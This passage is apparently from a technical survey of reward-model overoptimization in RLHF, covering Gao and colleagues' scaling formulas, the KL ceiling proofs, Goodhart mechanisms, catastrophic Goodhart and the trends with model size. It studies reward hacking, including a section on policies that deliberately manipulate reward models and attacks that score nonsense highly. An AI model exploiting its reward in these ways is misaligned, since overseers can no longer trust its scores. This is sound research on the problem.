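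For PPO, suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, also invented values. The ratio is 3, so the peak is at d = e², about 7.4, which is a KL of e⁴, about 55 nats. The gain at the peak is 0.1 × 7.4 = 0.74 standard deviations, and it returns to zero at e⁶, about 403 nats. Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimized summarization policy reached 250 nats, more than halfway to that zero point.

The PPO peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small error in that ratio moves it much further than it moves a best-of-n peak.

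Every curve from the same formula also has the same shape once it is scaled to its own peak. Write u for d divided by its value at the peak. The fraction of the peak gain is u(2 − u) for best-of-n and u(1 − log u) for PPO, whatever α and β are:

| KL as a multiple of the peak KL | Best-of-n, share of peak gain | PPO, share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
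| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

The curve is flat near its peak, so the peak is hard to measure, but a rough prediction of it is still useful. A PPO run that stops at half the peak KL loses only 5% of the available gain, and one that stops at twice the peak KL loses 8%.

### Why early measurements leave β uncertain

Early in a best-of-n run, αd is much larger than βd². The β term is only 5% of the α term at 1% of the peak KL and 16% at 10% of the peak KL, so a noisy measurement in this range provides information almost entirely about α.

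A fit can also overestimate both α and β, with errors that nearly cancel over the range the data cover but not beyond it. The invented curves below illustrate this. Within each algorithm, the first and last curves stay within about 0.01 standard deviations of the middle one up to the KL in the second column, which is a quarter of the KL at which the middle curve peaks.

| Algorithm | Agreement up to | α | β | Peak KL |
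|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 nat | 1.05 | 0.31 | 2.9 nats |
| | | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 nats |
| | | 0.95 | 0.19 | 6.3 nats |
| PPO | 14 nats | 0.31 | 0.11 | 38 nats |
| | | 0.30 | 0.10 | 55 nats |
| | | 0.29 | 0.09 | 85 nats |

For best-of-n, α varies by 5% either way and β by 24%, which moves the peak from an n of about 47 to about 1,400. Telling these curves apart before KL reaches 1 nat would require measuring gold reward to better than 0.01 standard deviations. Even a standard error of 0.01 takes 10,000 independent responses at each point if individual gold scores have a standard deviation of about 1.

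Suppose a developer measures gold reward at evenly spaced values of d from 0 to D, with the same independent noise at each point. For best-of-n, the usual regression formulas then give a standard error proportional to 1/D for α and 1/D² for β, so halving the range doubles the error in α and quadruples the error in β. If the measurements stop at half the d at which gold reward peaks, the percentage error in β is about five times that in α. In the PPO example, the ratio is about three.

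The noise in real best-of-n measurements is correlated across values of n. Gao and colleagues draw one large pool of responses per prompt and use an estimator from WebGPT to calculate the average score for every smaller n from that pool. This is efficient, but neighbouring points share most of their error. A best-of-n curve can therefore look smooth and still be wrong, and a regression that treats its points as independent will give error bars that are too narrow.

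The problem is less serious in practice for best-of-n than for PPO. A developer who is unsure where the peak is can draw more samples to see what happens beyond it without changing the model, whereas PPO requires training the model past the peak.

If α is already known from elsewhere, the standard error of β in the best-of-n regression falls to a quarter of its former size, because the fit can no longer offset a change in one coefficient with a change in the other. This is one reason it matters whether coefficients carry over from one reward model to the next.

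### Different formulas, same rise, different peaks

Besides estimating α and β, a developer has to choose the formula, and the early data may not be enough to settle that either. For example, the invented PPO curve with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 crosses a quadratic with the same α and a β of 0.0347 at 4 nats and 16 nats. Between those points, the two curves never differ by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

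| KL (nats) | Gain, d(0.3 − 0.0347d) | Gain, d(0.3 − 0.1 log d) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 55 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 75 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

The quadratic curve peaks at about 19 nats and the logarithmic curve at about 55. At 75 nats, the quadratic curve predicts that the whole gain is gone, while the logarithmic curve predicts that almost all of it remains. The two curves can also fit real data almost equally well, as in Rafailov and colleagues' fits to direct alignment runs.

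Aouad and colleagues found a similar tie when they related the best achievable gold reward to the number of preference comparisons, M, which ranged from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest reward model with noise-free labels, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance and a line in log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, the line in log M fit slightly better, at 95.4% against 95.1%. The two forms are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles over this 500-fold range, and a square root is nearly straight over a doubling. The data did rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The tie matters less here than it would for a gold-reward curve, because both forms keep rising and nobody is using them to locate a peak.

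A more flexible formula looks like a way to avoid choosing. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one that joins several power laws with smooth bends, which they call breaks. With a single break it is

$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{p}\,\left[1 + (x/s)^{1/w}\right]^{qw}}$$

In this formula, y is a performance measure and x is the quantity being varied, such as the amount of training data. The exponent p applies before the break, which occurs at x = s. The constant q sets how much the slope changes there on logarithmic axes, and w sets how gradual the change is. Each further break multiplies the denominator by another bracket with its own s, q and w. Unlike a plain power law, the formula can rise and then fall. With enough segments it can fit any smooth curve of one variable, so a good fit on the early part of a curve is no evidence that it will predict a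 later bend. Data from before a break constrain that break's three constants poorly, just as they do β.

In one experiment, they trained a small model to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of different sizes. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples. They could predict the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included some runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break.

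Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the formula to several inputs at once. They report that whenever performance turns around, the turn seems to follow a sum of two opposing power laws. With a single input and an error measure y, where lower is better, this is

$$y = b\,x^{-c} + g\,x^{h}, \qquad \text{with its minimum where } x^{\,c+h} = \frac{bc}{gh}$$

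The peak's location depends on all four constants. Well before the peak, the first term dominates, so the data determine b and c well but contain little information about g and h. The best-of-n formula for gold reward has the same problem, with two constants instead of four.

Their comparisons also show why fit quality is a poor way to choose a formula for extrapolation. In one experiment they varied the learning rate, the size of the initial weights and the number of training steps, and fitted two formulas with the same number of constants, only one of which had the opposing terms built in. That formula's error was 8% lower than the other's on the data used for fitting and 37% lower on held-out data beyond that range, because its opposing terms matched the shape of the turn.

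Neither paper tests gold reward against KL, so it is unclear whether these flexible forms would locate its peak better than Gao and colleagues' two-constant formulas. A more flexible form would still need data near the peak. Even when Caballero and colleagues simulated one of their scaling curves without noise, they could extrapolate accurately past a break only if the fitted points were close enough to it.

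## Why does true reward rise with the square root of KL and then fall?

A short proof explains the rise by showing that, if reward has Gaussian tails under the reference policy, no policy at a given KL can gain more than a fixed multiple of the square root of that KL. The fall usually happens because the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. The available theory bounds these errors but doesn't predict where the peak will be. If the errors have heavy tails, there may be no smooth peak.

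### A ceiling on the gain

The proof that Aouad and colleagues give takes only a few lines. Let Q be the distribution of responses under the reference policy and P the distribution under the optimized policy. For any function f of a response, the entropy inequality holds:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q\left[e^{f}\right]$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand side minus the left is a KL, which is never negative. It is the KL from P to the distribution obtained by multiplying each response's probability under Q by e^f and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

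Suppose that reward r is normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the KL is at most K.

1. Choose f = t(r − μ) for some positive number t. The left-hand side becomes t times the gain in reward.
2. For a normal distribution, the average of e^(t(r − μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2), so the last term is t²σ²/2.
3. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2, which is true for every positive t.
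4. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(K/2). Therefore

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

A KL budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations (σ), and a gain of 4 requires at least 8 nats. The relevant σ is the spread in reward among responses to the same prompt, because the policy can't choose its prompts.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same ceiling for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. He points out that a better algorithm can't exceed this ceiling, which rises only if the reference policy's rewards have a wider spread or heavier tails.

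The ceiling is also attainable when rewards are normally distributed. Reweighting each response by e^(tr), the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem with λ = 1/t, raises the mean reward by tσ², which equals the ceiling at the resulting KL of t²σ²/2 nats. Best-of-n reaches 92% of the ceiling at n = 10 and 94% at n = 1,000.

This ceiling applies at any distance from the reference policy, whereas Bai and colleagues' argument for a straight line in √KL applied only near it. The ceiling also applies to gold reward, using gold reward's own σ. If gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, α in the best-of-n formula can't exceed √2, about 1.4. The PPO formula exceeds the ceiling near zero KL, but in the invented PPO example it does so only below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

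The square-root ceiling doesn't explain the fall, because it keeps rising with KL. The same proof with the sign of the reward reversed gives a floor of −σ√(2K), so at 8 nats gold reward could have changed by anything from −4 to +4 standard deviations. If we optimized gold reward directly, it could follow the ceiling and would never fall, so the fall must come from the difference between proxy and gold reward.

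### Selecting for noise

Gao and colleagues discuss that difference using a classification of Goodhart effects by Manheim and Garrabrant. Its simplest case, regressional Goodhart, is a proxy equal to gold reward X plus independent noise Z. Picking responses with high proxy scores then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normal, the expected gold reward at a proxy score x̂ is

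$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, gold reward accounts for 1/1.25, or 0.8, of the proxy's variance. A response that scores 3 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2.4 points above average on gold reward. Best-of-1,000 raises proxy reward by 3.62 and gold reward by 2.90. A perfect proxy would have raised gold reward by 3.24.

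Gold reward keeps rising even when the noise is much larger. With a noise standard deviation of 2, gold reward averages only 0.2 times proxy reward, but it still rises from 0.69 at n = 10 to 1.45 at n = 1,000. Because this fraction is a positive constant, gold reward rises whenever proxy reward does.

The normality assumption can be relaxed a good deal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of true reward and has light enough tails, and true reward has no upper limit, then true reward grows without limit as optimization gets stronger. Gao and colleagues' measured curves do turn down, so they conclude that either the noise violates their assumptions or something else causes the decline.

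### Leaving the training distribution

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that the fall is mainly due to extremal Goodhart, where the policy moves to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. The paper gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even past the length where they stop being better.

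For gold reward to fall rather than level off, extra length must make answers worse, not just stop helping. An invented example shows how this can produce a smooth peak. Let L be an answer's length in standard deviations from the average, normally distributed under the reference policy, and let true reward be L − L²/8. True reward rises until L = 4 and then falls. Over 97% of the reference policy's answers have L below 2, where a straight line fits true reward well, so a reward model could easily learn the proxy r̂ = L. Its correlation with true reward on the reference policy's answers is 0.98.

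Reweighting answers by their proxy score shifts the average length by some amount s, at a cost of s²/2 nats. The true gain is s − s²/8. Since s is √2 times d, this becomes

$$\text{true gain} = d\,(1.41 - 0.25\,d)$$

That is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with true reward peaking at 8 nats and back to its starting value by 32. The match partly depends on the shape of the length penalty, since a different shape would give another curve, and the example doesn't produce the logarithm in the PPO formula. But it shows that even when a proxy looks nearly perfect on the reference policy's responses, true reward can still peak at a KL that optimization can reach.

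Mroueh derives a bound of a similar shape for reinforcement learning. He assumes that the proxy overestimates gold reward by more and more as the policy drifts, at a rate of at least δ per nat. The ceiling on the gold gain then drops to

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})} - \delta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the policy trained on the proxy, and π* is the policy that the same penalty would produce from gold reward. If the two KLs were equal, this would again be a quadratic in d. Mroueh offers it as an explanation of the dip, but it assumes that the overestimate grows, which is most of what needs explaining.

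The assumption is at least the right kind, because a lasting fall in gold reward while proxy reward keeps climbing requires errors that keep growing. If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε on any response, gold gain can't be more than 2ε below proxy gain, however hard we optimize.

### Reading α and β

Because proxy reward is roughly linear in d, Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between its slope and α as the amount of noise selection. They attribute β mostly to failures outside the training distribution, so they take a smaller β to mean a more robust reward model. Under this interpretation, collecting fresh preference data between rounds of RLHF does not reduce noise selection, because the benefit of extra rounds in their formula comes entirely from the β term.

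This is an interpretation, and they present it as one. They ran no experiment that varied one mechanism while holding the other fixed.

A smaller β can result from a noisier reward model rather than a more robust one. Suppose we add independent noise to the proxy in the length example, with the same variance as length. Half of the KL then comes from selecting for noise, which lowers α from 1.41 to 1 and β from 0.25 to 0.125. The peak in true reward moves from 8 nats to 16, but its height stays at 2.

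### Coverage and rare mistakes

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the peak without assuming any particular shape for the errors. Their analysis needs the reward model's root-mean-square error ε on the reference policy's responses, and a quantity called coverage, which measures how readily the reference policy produces good responses. For a good target policy π*, the coverage coefficient is

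$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{*}}\left[\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

C equals 1 plus the χ² divergence between the two policies, and a large C means poor coverage. If good responses make up 10% of what the reference policy writes, the policy that writes only those responses has C = 10.

For rewards between 0 and R, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-n falls short of the target policy by at most about

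$$\frac{R\,C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as under the reference policy, which can multiply the mean squared error by up to n.

In a second invented example of the trade-off, one in 1,000 responses to a prompt is a trap that is worthless but gets the top proxy score. The reward model is right about everything else, so ε is only about 0.03. Best-of-n succeeds if it draws at least one good response and no trap. The table gives its chance of success.

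| n | Good responses are 10% of draws | Good responses are 1% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 9% |
| 44 | 95% | 34% |
| 239 | 79% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |

True reward peaks at n = 44 with better coverage and at n = 239 with poorer coverage. The second peak is also lower, although the trap is just as rare. Huang and colleagues' bound suggests an n of around (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives 46 and 215. The bound leaves out constants, so agreement this close is luck.

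A curve averaged over these two prompts would peak at about n = 170, which is too many samples for the first prompt and too few for the second. Huang and colleagues warn more generally that the safe sample size may be impossible to know for an individual prompt.

They also prove that on some problems the loss grows about as fast as √n·ε, so removing the second term requires a different algorithm rather than a better analysis. Their algorithm uses the samples to imitate a policy with a χ² penalty, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, accuracy with best-of-n rose and then fell, while their method kept its gains.

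### Heavy-tailed errors

The proof of the ceiling used the average of e^(t(r − μ)). If the distribution of r is heavy-tailed, meaning its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, this average is infinite for every positive t and there is no ceiling.

Kwa and colleagues show how bad this can be. For any heavy-tailed reward, they construct policies with proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL as close to zero as one likes. Choose a high threshold t, and make the policy exceed it with probability c/t. That adds at least about c to the average reward, since the responses involved score above t. If p is the probability of exceeding t under the reference policy, the KL is roughly

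$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{p}$$

Suppose a policy raises its mean reward by a fixed amount by moving a little probability onto outputs with reward above a high threshold t. If p is the probability that the original policy's reward exceeds t, the KL required is roughly proportional to log(1/p)/t. For a standard normal reward, log(1/p) is about t²/2, so the KL required grows with t. For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL required approaches zero as t increases.

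Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability t⁻³, and the policy shifts a fraction 10/t of its responses to ones with errors above t. At t = 1,000, this changes 1% of responses and raises the average proxy reward by about 15 points (17 standard deviations), with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, the gain is the same but the KL divergence is only 0.0024 nats. If the proxy reward were normally distributed, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats could raise the average by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

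If gold reward is normally distributed, the ceiling still applies to it, so at 0.0024 nats it can't rise by more than 0.07 standard deviations. Proxy reward has risen sharply while gold reward has barely changed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and a KL budget doesn't prevent it.

Heavy tails also create an exception to the rule that independent noise can't turn the curve down. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than true reward's, expected true reward returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. It can't fall below that average, because for any given amount of noise, a better response is more likely to pass the threshold. So if gold reward ends up below its starting point, the errors must be related to response quality.

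PPO may not find such policies, because it learns from responses it samples, and in the example above the reference policy exceeds 1,000 only once in a billion responses. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and that a bounded reward would prevent the problem.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. A search for adversarial sequences found some with higher scores, but using the best one in 1% of responses would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

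This is decent but not conclusive evidence that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a danger for those two models, because the search covered a tiny part of the space, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

Light-tailed errors shouldn't cause overoptimization if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think it happens anyway because the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, overoptimization occurs without bias or a heavy tail. Errors average zero at every level of quality, but they are large for mediocre responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest proxy scores therefore go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so strong selection on the proxy yields average quality.

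Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavy by raising the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these scores with GRPO, a relative of PPO. Gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize large probability ratios more heavily.

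The transformation doesn't change which of two responses scores higher, so it would have no effect on best-of-n. Two reward models that rank every response identically can therefore have the same best-of-n curve but very different reinforcement-learning curves. Best-of-n is also safer under heavy tails because it can't multiply any response's probability by more than n. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, the proxy gain from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n.

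### A policy that manipulates the reward model

The explanations so far assume that the policy exploits the reward model's errors without trying to. Gao and colleagues also describe adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the reward model. They thought their GPT-3-series models were too weak to do this, but warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could. Today's models are far stronger, so the warning is more relevant than it was in 2022.

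Reward models have weaknesses that a policy can exploit. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with an existing attack that feeds raw token numbers to an 8-billion-parameter reward model and leaves out the prompt. This kind of attack can earn high scores for nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the attacked reward model's score kept rising, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. The set-up is artificial, and the policy's behavior came from the training signal rather than a plan.

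A policy that deliberately manipulates the reward model could make a forecast less accurate than drift into unfamiliar responses would. Two coefficients can describe the drift because it is gradual. But a policy that finds a reliable trick can switch to it with only a small increase in KL, and Gao and colleagues suggest that such manipulation may come with abrupt changes that break the trends. Measurements taken before the policy found the trick would still fit the usual formula well.

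## How do the coefficients change with reward model size, preference data and policy size?

Reward-model size has the most regular effect on the coefficients. α and β change smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the reward model grows, so a developer can estimate the curve for a size that nobody has optimized against yet. More preference data also raises the peak, but less predictably. One proposed rule gives the rate at which a KL budget should grow with data, but the accompanying experiments tested the peak's height, not its location. A larger policy barely moved the peak in the original experiments. Later work gives some reason to doubt that this holds generally, though it doesn't identify the KL at which the peaks occur.

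### Trends across reward-model sizes

Gao and colleagues varied only the reward model's size, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For best-of-n, α and β both change smoothly, roughly in proportion to the log of the parameter count. For PPO, a single α fits every reward model, and only β differs between the curves. With both algorithms, β falls as the reward model grows.

In the PPO formula, α is the gain at 1 nat. With a constant α, a tiny reward model and one a thousand times larger do about equally well at 1 nat and differ only at higher KL, so gold measurements near 1 nat can't be used to predict how much a larger reward model will help.

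Gao and colleagues plot the coefficients without printing their values, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose α is 0.3 for every reward model and β falls by 0.01 with each tenfold increase in size. A developer has measured the first three rows and reads the last β off the trend line:

| Reward-model parameters | β | Peak KL (nats) | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.12 | 20 | 0.54 |
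| 300 million | 0.11 | 32 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 0.10 | 55 | 0.74 |
| 30 billion (predicted) | 0.09 | 106 | 0.93 |

Equal steps in β change the peak KL by growing factors, from 1.6 to 1.9, because the peak KL depends exponentially on α/β. An error of up to 5% in the predicted β, in either direction, could put the predicted peak anywhere from 77 to 151 nats. But PPO curves are so flat near the top that stopping at either value would lose at most 2% of the available gain. Even if β stopped following the trend and stayed at 0.10, a run that stopped at 106 nats would lose only 7%.

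Predicting the peak for best-of-n requires extrapolating both α and β. Suppose α goes from 0.9 to 1.0 and β from 0.25 to 0.20 as the reward model grows from 300 million to 3 billion parameters. The peak then moves from 3.2 to 6.3 nats, or from an n of about 68 to about 1,400. If another tenfold increase changes the coefficients by the same amounts, α is 1.1, β is 0.15 and the peak is at 13.4 nats. Reaching it would take 1.9 million samples per prompt, so the peak may be out of reach for best-of-n with a large reward model.

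In the same example, β would reach zero at 30 trillion parameters, and beyond that size the formula would have no peak. Any β that falls linearly with the logarithm of size eventually reaches zero, so this trend can't continue forever.

The trend also comes from the same runs as the curves. Gao and colleagues use it to calculate peak scores for different sizes, but they don't describe testing it on a size left out of the fit. They mostly used default PPO settings and note that other settings might produce different trends.

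*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an independent study, replaced the GPT-3 models with open Pythia models and used a reward model trained on human preferences as gold. Best-of-n gold scores followed similar trends when reward-model size varied with the dataset fixed at 46,000 comparisons, and when dataset size varied with the reward model fixed at 44 million parameters. The experimenters had to flip 25% of the labels to make overoptimization easy to see at the values of n they could run. These results support the direction of Gao and colleagues' trends more than their logarithmic form.

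Results on ordinary benchmarks are more mixed. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) ran PPO against reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters trained on the same data. The larger one gave consistently better results in mathematics, science questions and coding. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it started ahead, but its score fell more as the number of responses sampled in training grew. On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of how well models answer users, the smaller reward model was clearly better. The paper suggests that the larger one may have overfitted noise in the preference data. Gao and colleagues' labels had no such noise, because the response that the gold model scored higher was always labelled as preferred. Their trend may therefore overstate how much a larger reward model gains from human labels.

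### The effect of more comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data for PPO using a 12-million-parameter reward model. For best-of-n, they tried every combination of reward-model size and dataset size. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the coefficients changed less regularly with dataset size than with reward-model size, and the paper gives no formula for how they depend on dataset size.

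Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing, whatever their size. Their loss on held-out comparisons stayed close to 0.693 (log 2), which is what a coin flip would score. Gao and colleagues checked whether these models had simply had too few training steps:

| Training | Comparisons processed | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 2,000 | 0.686 |
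| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 8,000 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 8,000 | 0.655 |

Four passes over the same data didn't change the gold score after optimization, but four times as much new data improved it substantially. Even a loss of 0.655 is only a modest improvement over chance, since it corresponds to giving the preferred response a probability of about 52%.

The threshold of 2,000 comparisons probably isn't universal. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models didn't pass it much earlier than small ones. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and they thought it might be an artefact of their set-up. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments with newer models, a smooth curve fits the peak scores of ten reward models trained on 600 comparisons or more. The spacing of the dataset sizes implies that two or three of those models had about 2,000 comparisons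 or fewer.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization. If they are, a developer could measure the loss before starting and ignore reward model size and data. They compared held-out loss with the gold score of best-of-1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for the idea. The test uses only one point on each curve, at 5.9 nats, where two reward models could have the same gold score even if the score is still rising for one and already falling for the other.

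### A rule for growing the budget with the data

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the best achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, and that K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M.

The theory uses a simplified model with a fixed set of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p is the fraction of the set relevant to any one prompt. The M comparisons are between pairs of responses chosen before the prompt or the rewards are known.

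1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The policy knows nothing about the others, so choosing one of them gives an average reward.
2. For a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared responses are candidates.
3. Even if the comparisons revealed the reward of every one of them exactly, the policy could do no better than choose the best. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.
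4. The KL budget separately limits the gain to σ√(2K), as the entropy inequality showed. The policy is subject to both limits:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

When the KL budget K is small, it limits the gain, and a larger budget allows a larger gain. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), the amount of data limits the gain instead, and more KL can't help. Aouad and colleagues simplify this threshold to the rule K ~ log(pM). Under this rule, ten times as much data adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the budget, and doubling the data adds 0.7 nats.

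For best-of-n, n should grow in proportion to the number of preference comparisons. The KL is close to log n − 1 for large n, so adding 2.3 nats requires ten times as many samples.

The 2.3 nats come from an upper limit that real data may not reach. To show that a gain of this kind is achievable, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which ranks them completely. About p√(2M) of them are candidates for a given prompt, and for large M the best one gives a gain of about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))). Because of the square root inside the logarithm, ten times the data adds only half as much in this construction, about 1.15 nats. The corresponding n grows with the square root of M. Noisy labels don't change this result in the limit of many comparisons, because ranking the responses by their share of wins then gets close enough to the true order.

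The two versions differ widely at realistic sizes. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the upper limit stops rising at 8.7 nats (an n of about 16,000), while the achievable gain stops at 2.0 nats (an n of about 20). Nobody knows p for a real dataset. Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized measure of how well preference data generalize across prompts. If p is ten times smaller, the suggested budget falls by 2.3 nats. At most, then, one could use the rule to adjust a budget that has already worked, when the dataset grows and nothing else changes.

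### How well the experiments support the rule

The experiments use Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and proxies based on Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The prompts come from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and about a third of them concern coding. The researchers used a 4-billion-parameter model to sample 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then paired the responses, giving 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all. They trained proxies on amounts of data ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set.

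They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.0 nats. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n and fitted these peak scores with a + b√(log M). The fit explains 99% of the variance for the two smaller proxies and 97% for the largest.

Results were similar when noise flipped about a third of the preference labels, and when the researchers reweighted the 8,192 responses by the exponential of their proxy scores instead of picking the one with the highest score. The relation held even though gold scores on the four prompts they examined weren't quite normal, with longer lower tails than upper ones.

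This is good evidence that the achievable gain grows very slowly with data. It is much weaker evidence for the KL rule, because the fits are to the height of the peak, which for best-of-n is α/2 times its location in d. If α didn't depend on the amount of data, a peak gain proportional to √(log M) would imply a peak KL proportional to log M, which matches the rule. But a reward model trained on more comparisons should also be better at picking good responses at low KL, which would raise α. Some or all of the extra height could therefore come from a steeper rise, in which case the peak would move less than the rule suggests.

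The experiments could also have tested the peak's location, since finding the peak score means finding the best n. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the 2.3-nat version of the rule predicts a shift of 6.2 nats and the 1.15-nat version a shift of 3.1. If the largest dataset peaked at 8.0 nats, the smallest should peak at an n of about 15 under the first version and about 360 under the second. That difference is big enough to show up even on a flat curve. Aouad and colleagues report no fit of peak location against dataset size.

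The theory doesn't explain overoptimization either. Its upper limit levels off when K passes log(1 + 2pM) and never falls. In the proof that the gain is achievable, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's gold reward given the data. A policy's average proxy reward therefore equals its average gold reward, and optimizing the proxy harder can't reduce gold reward. The rule thus marks the point where further gains run out. With a flawed reward model, gold reward could start falling well before that point. Aouad and colleagues' warning that a larger budget risks overoptimization is based on experience with real reward models.

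For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well, so the shape of the law isn't settled there. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M). The fitted curve also differs slightly from the theoretical one, which has log p inside the square root instead of a free constant outside it.

Two features of the study limit how far its result applies to ordinary training. First, the study trained no policy, because both methods only choose among responses that the reference policy had already written. Second, every prompt had 300 comparisons and the datasets grew only by adding prompts, so the smallest covers just two prompts. A dataset with one comparison for each of 300,000 prompts is very different from one with 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts, and it could support a different budget. Aouad and colleagues list policy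 training and human preferences as still to be tested.

### Policy size with a fixed reward model

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. They saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

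If the peak is lower but at the same KL, α and β shrink by the same factor. For example, if the larger policy gains 20% less, both coefficients are 20% smaller and α/β doesn't change. A developer could then find the KL budget with a small, cheap policy and use it for a large one, provided the reward model stays the same.

The result surprised Gao and colleagues, who had expected a larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. One explanation they offer treats RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A larger policy would then model what people write more accurately, without putting more optimization pressure on the reward model. They stress that they tried only two sizes and could have missed a trend. Other researchers already rely on the finding. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites it to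 justify its choice of policy for studying repeated rounds of training.

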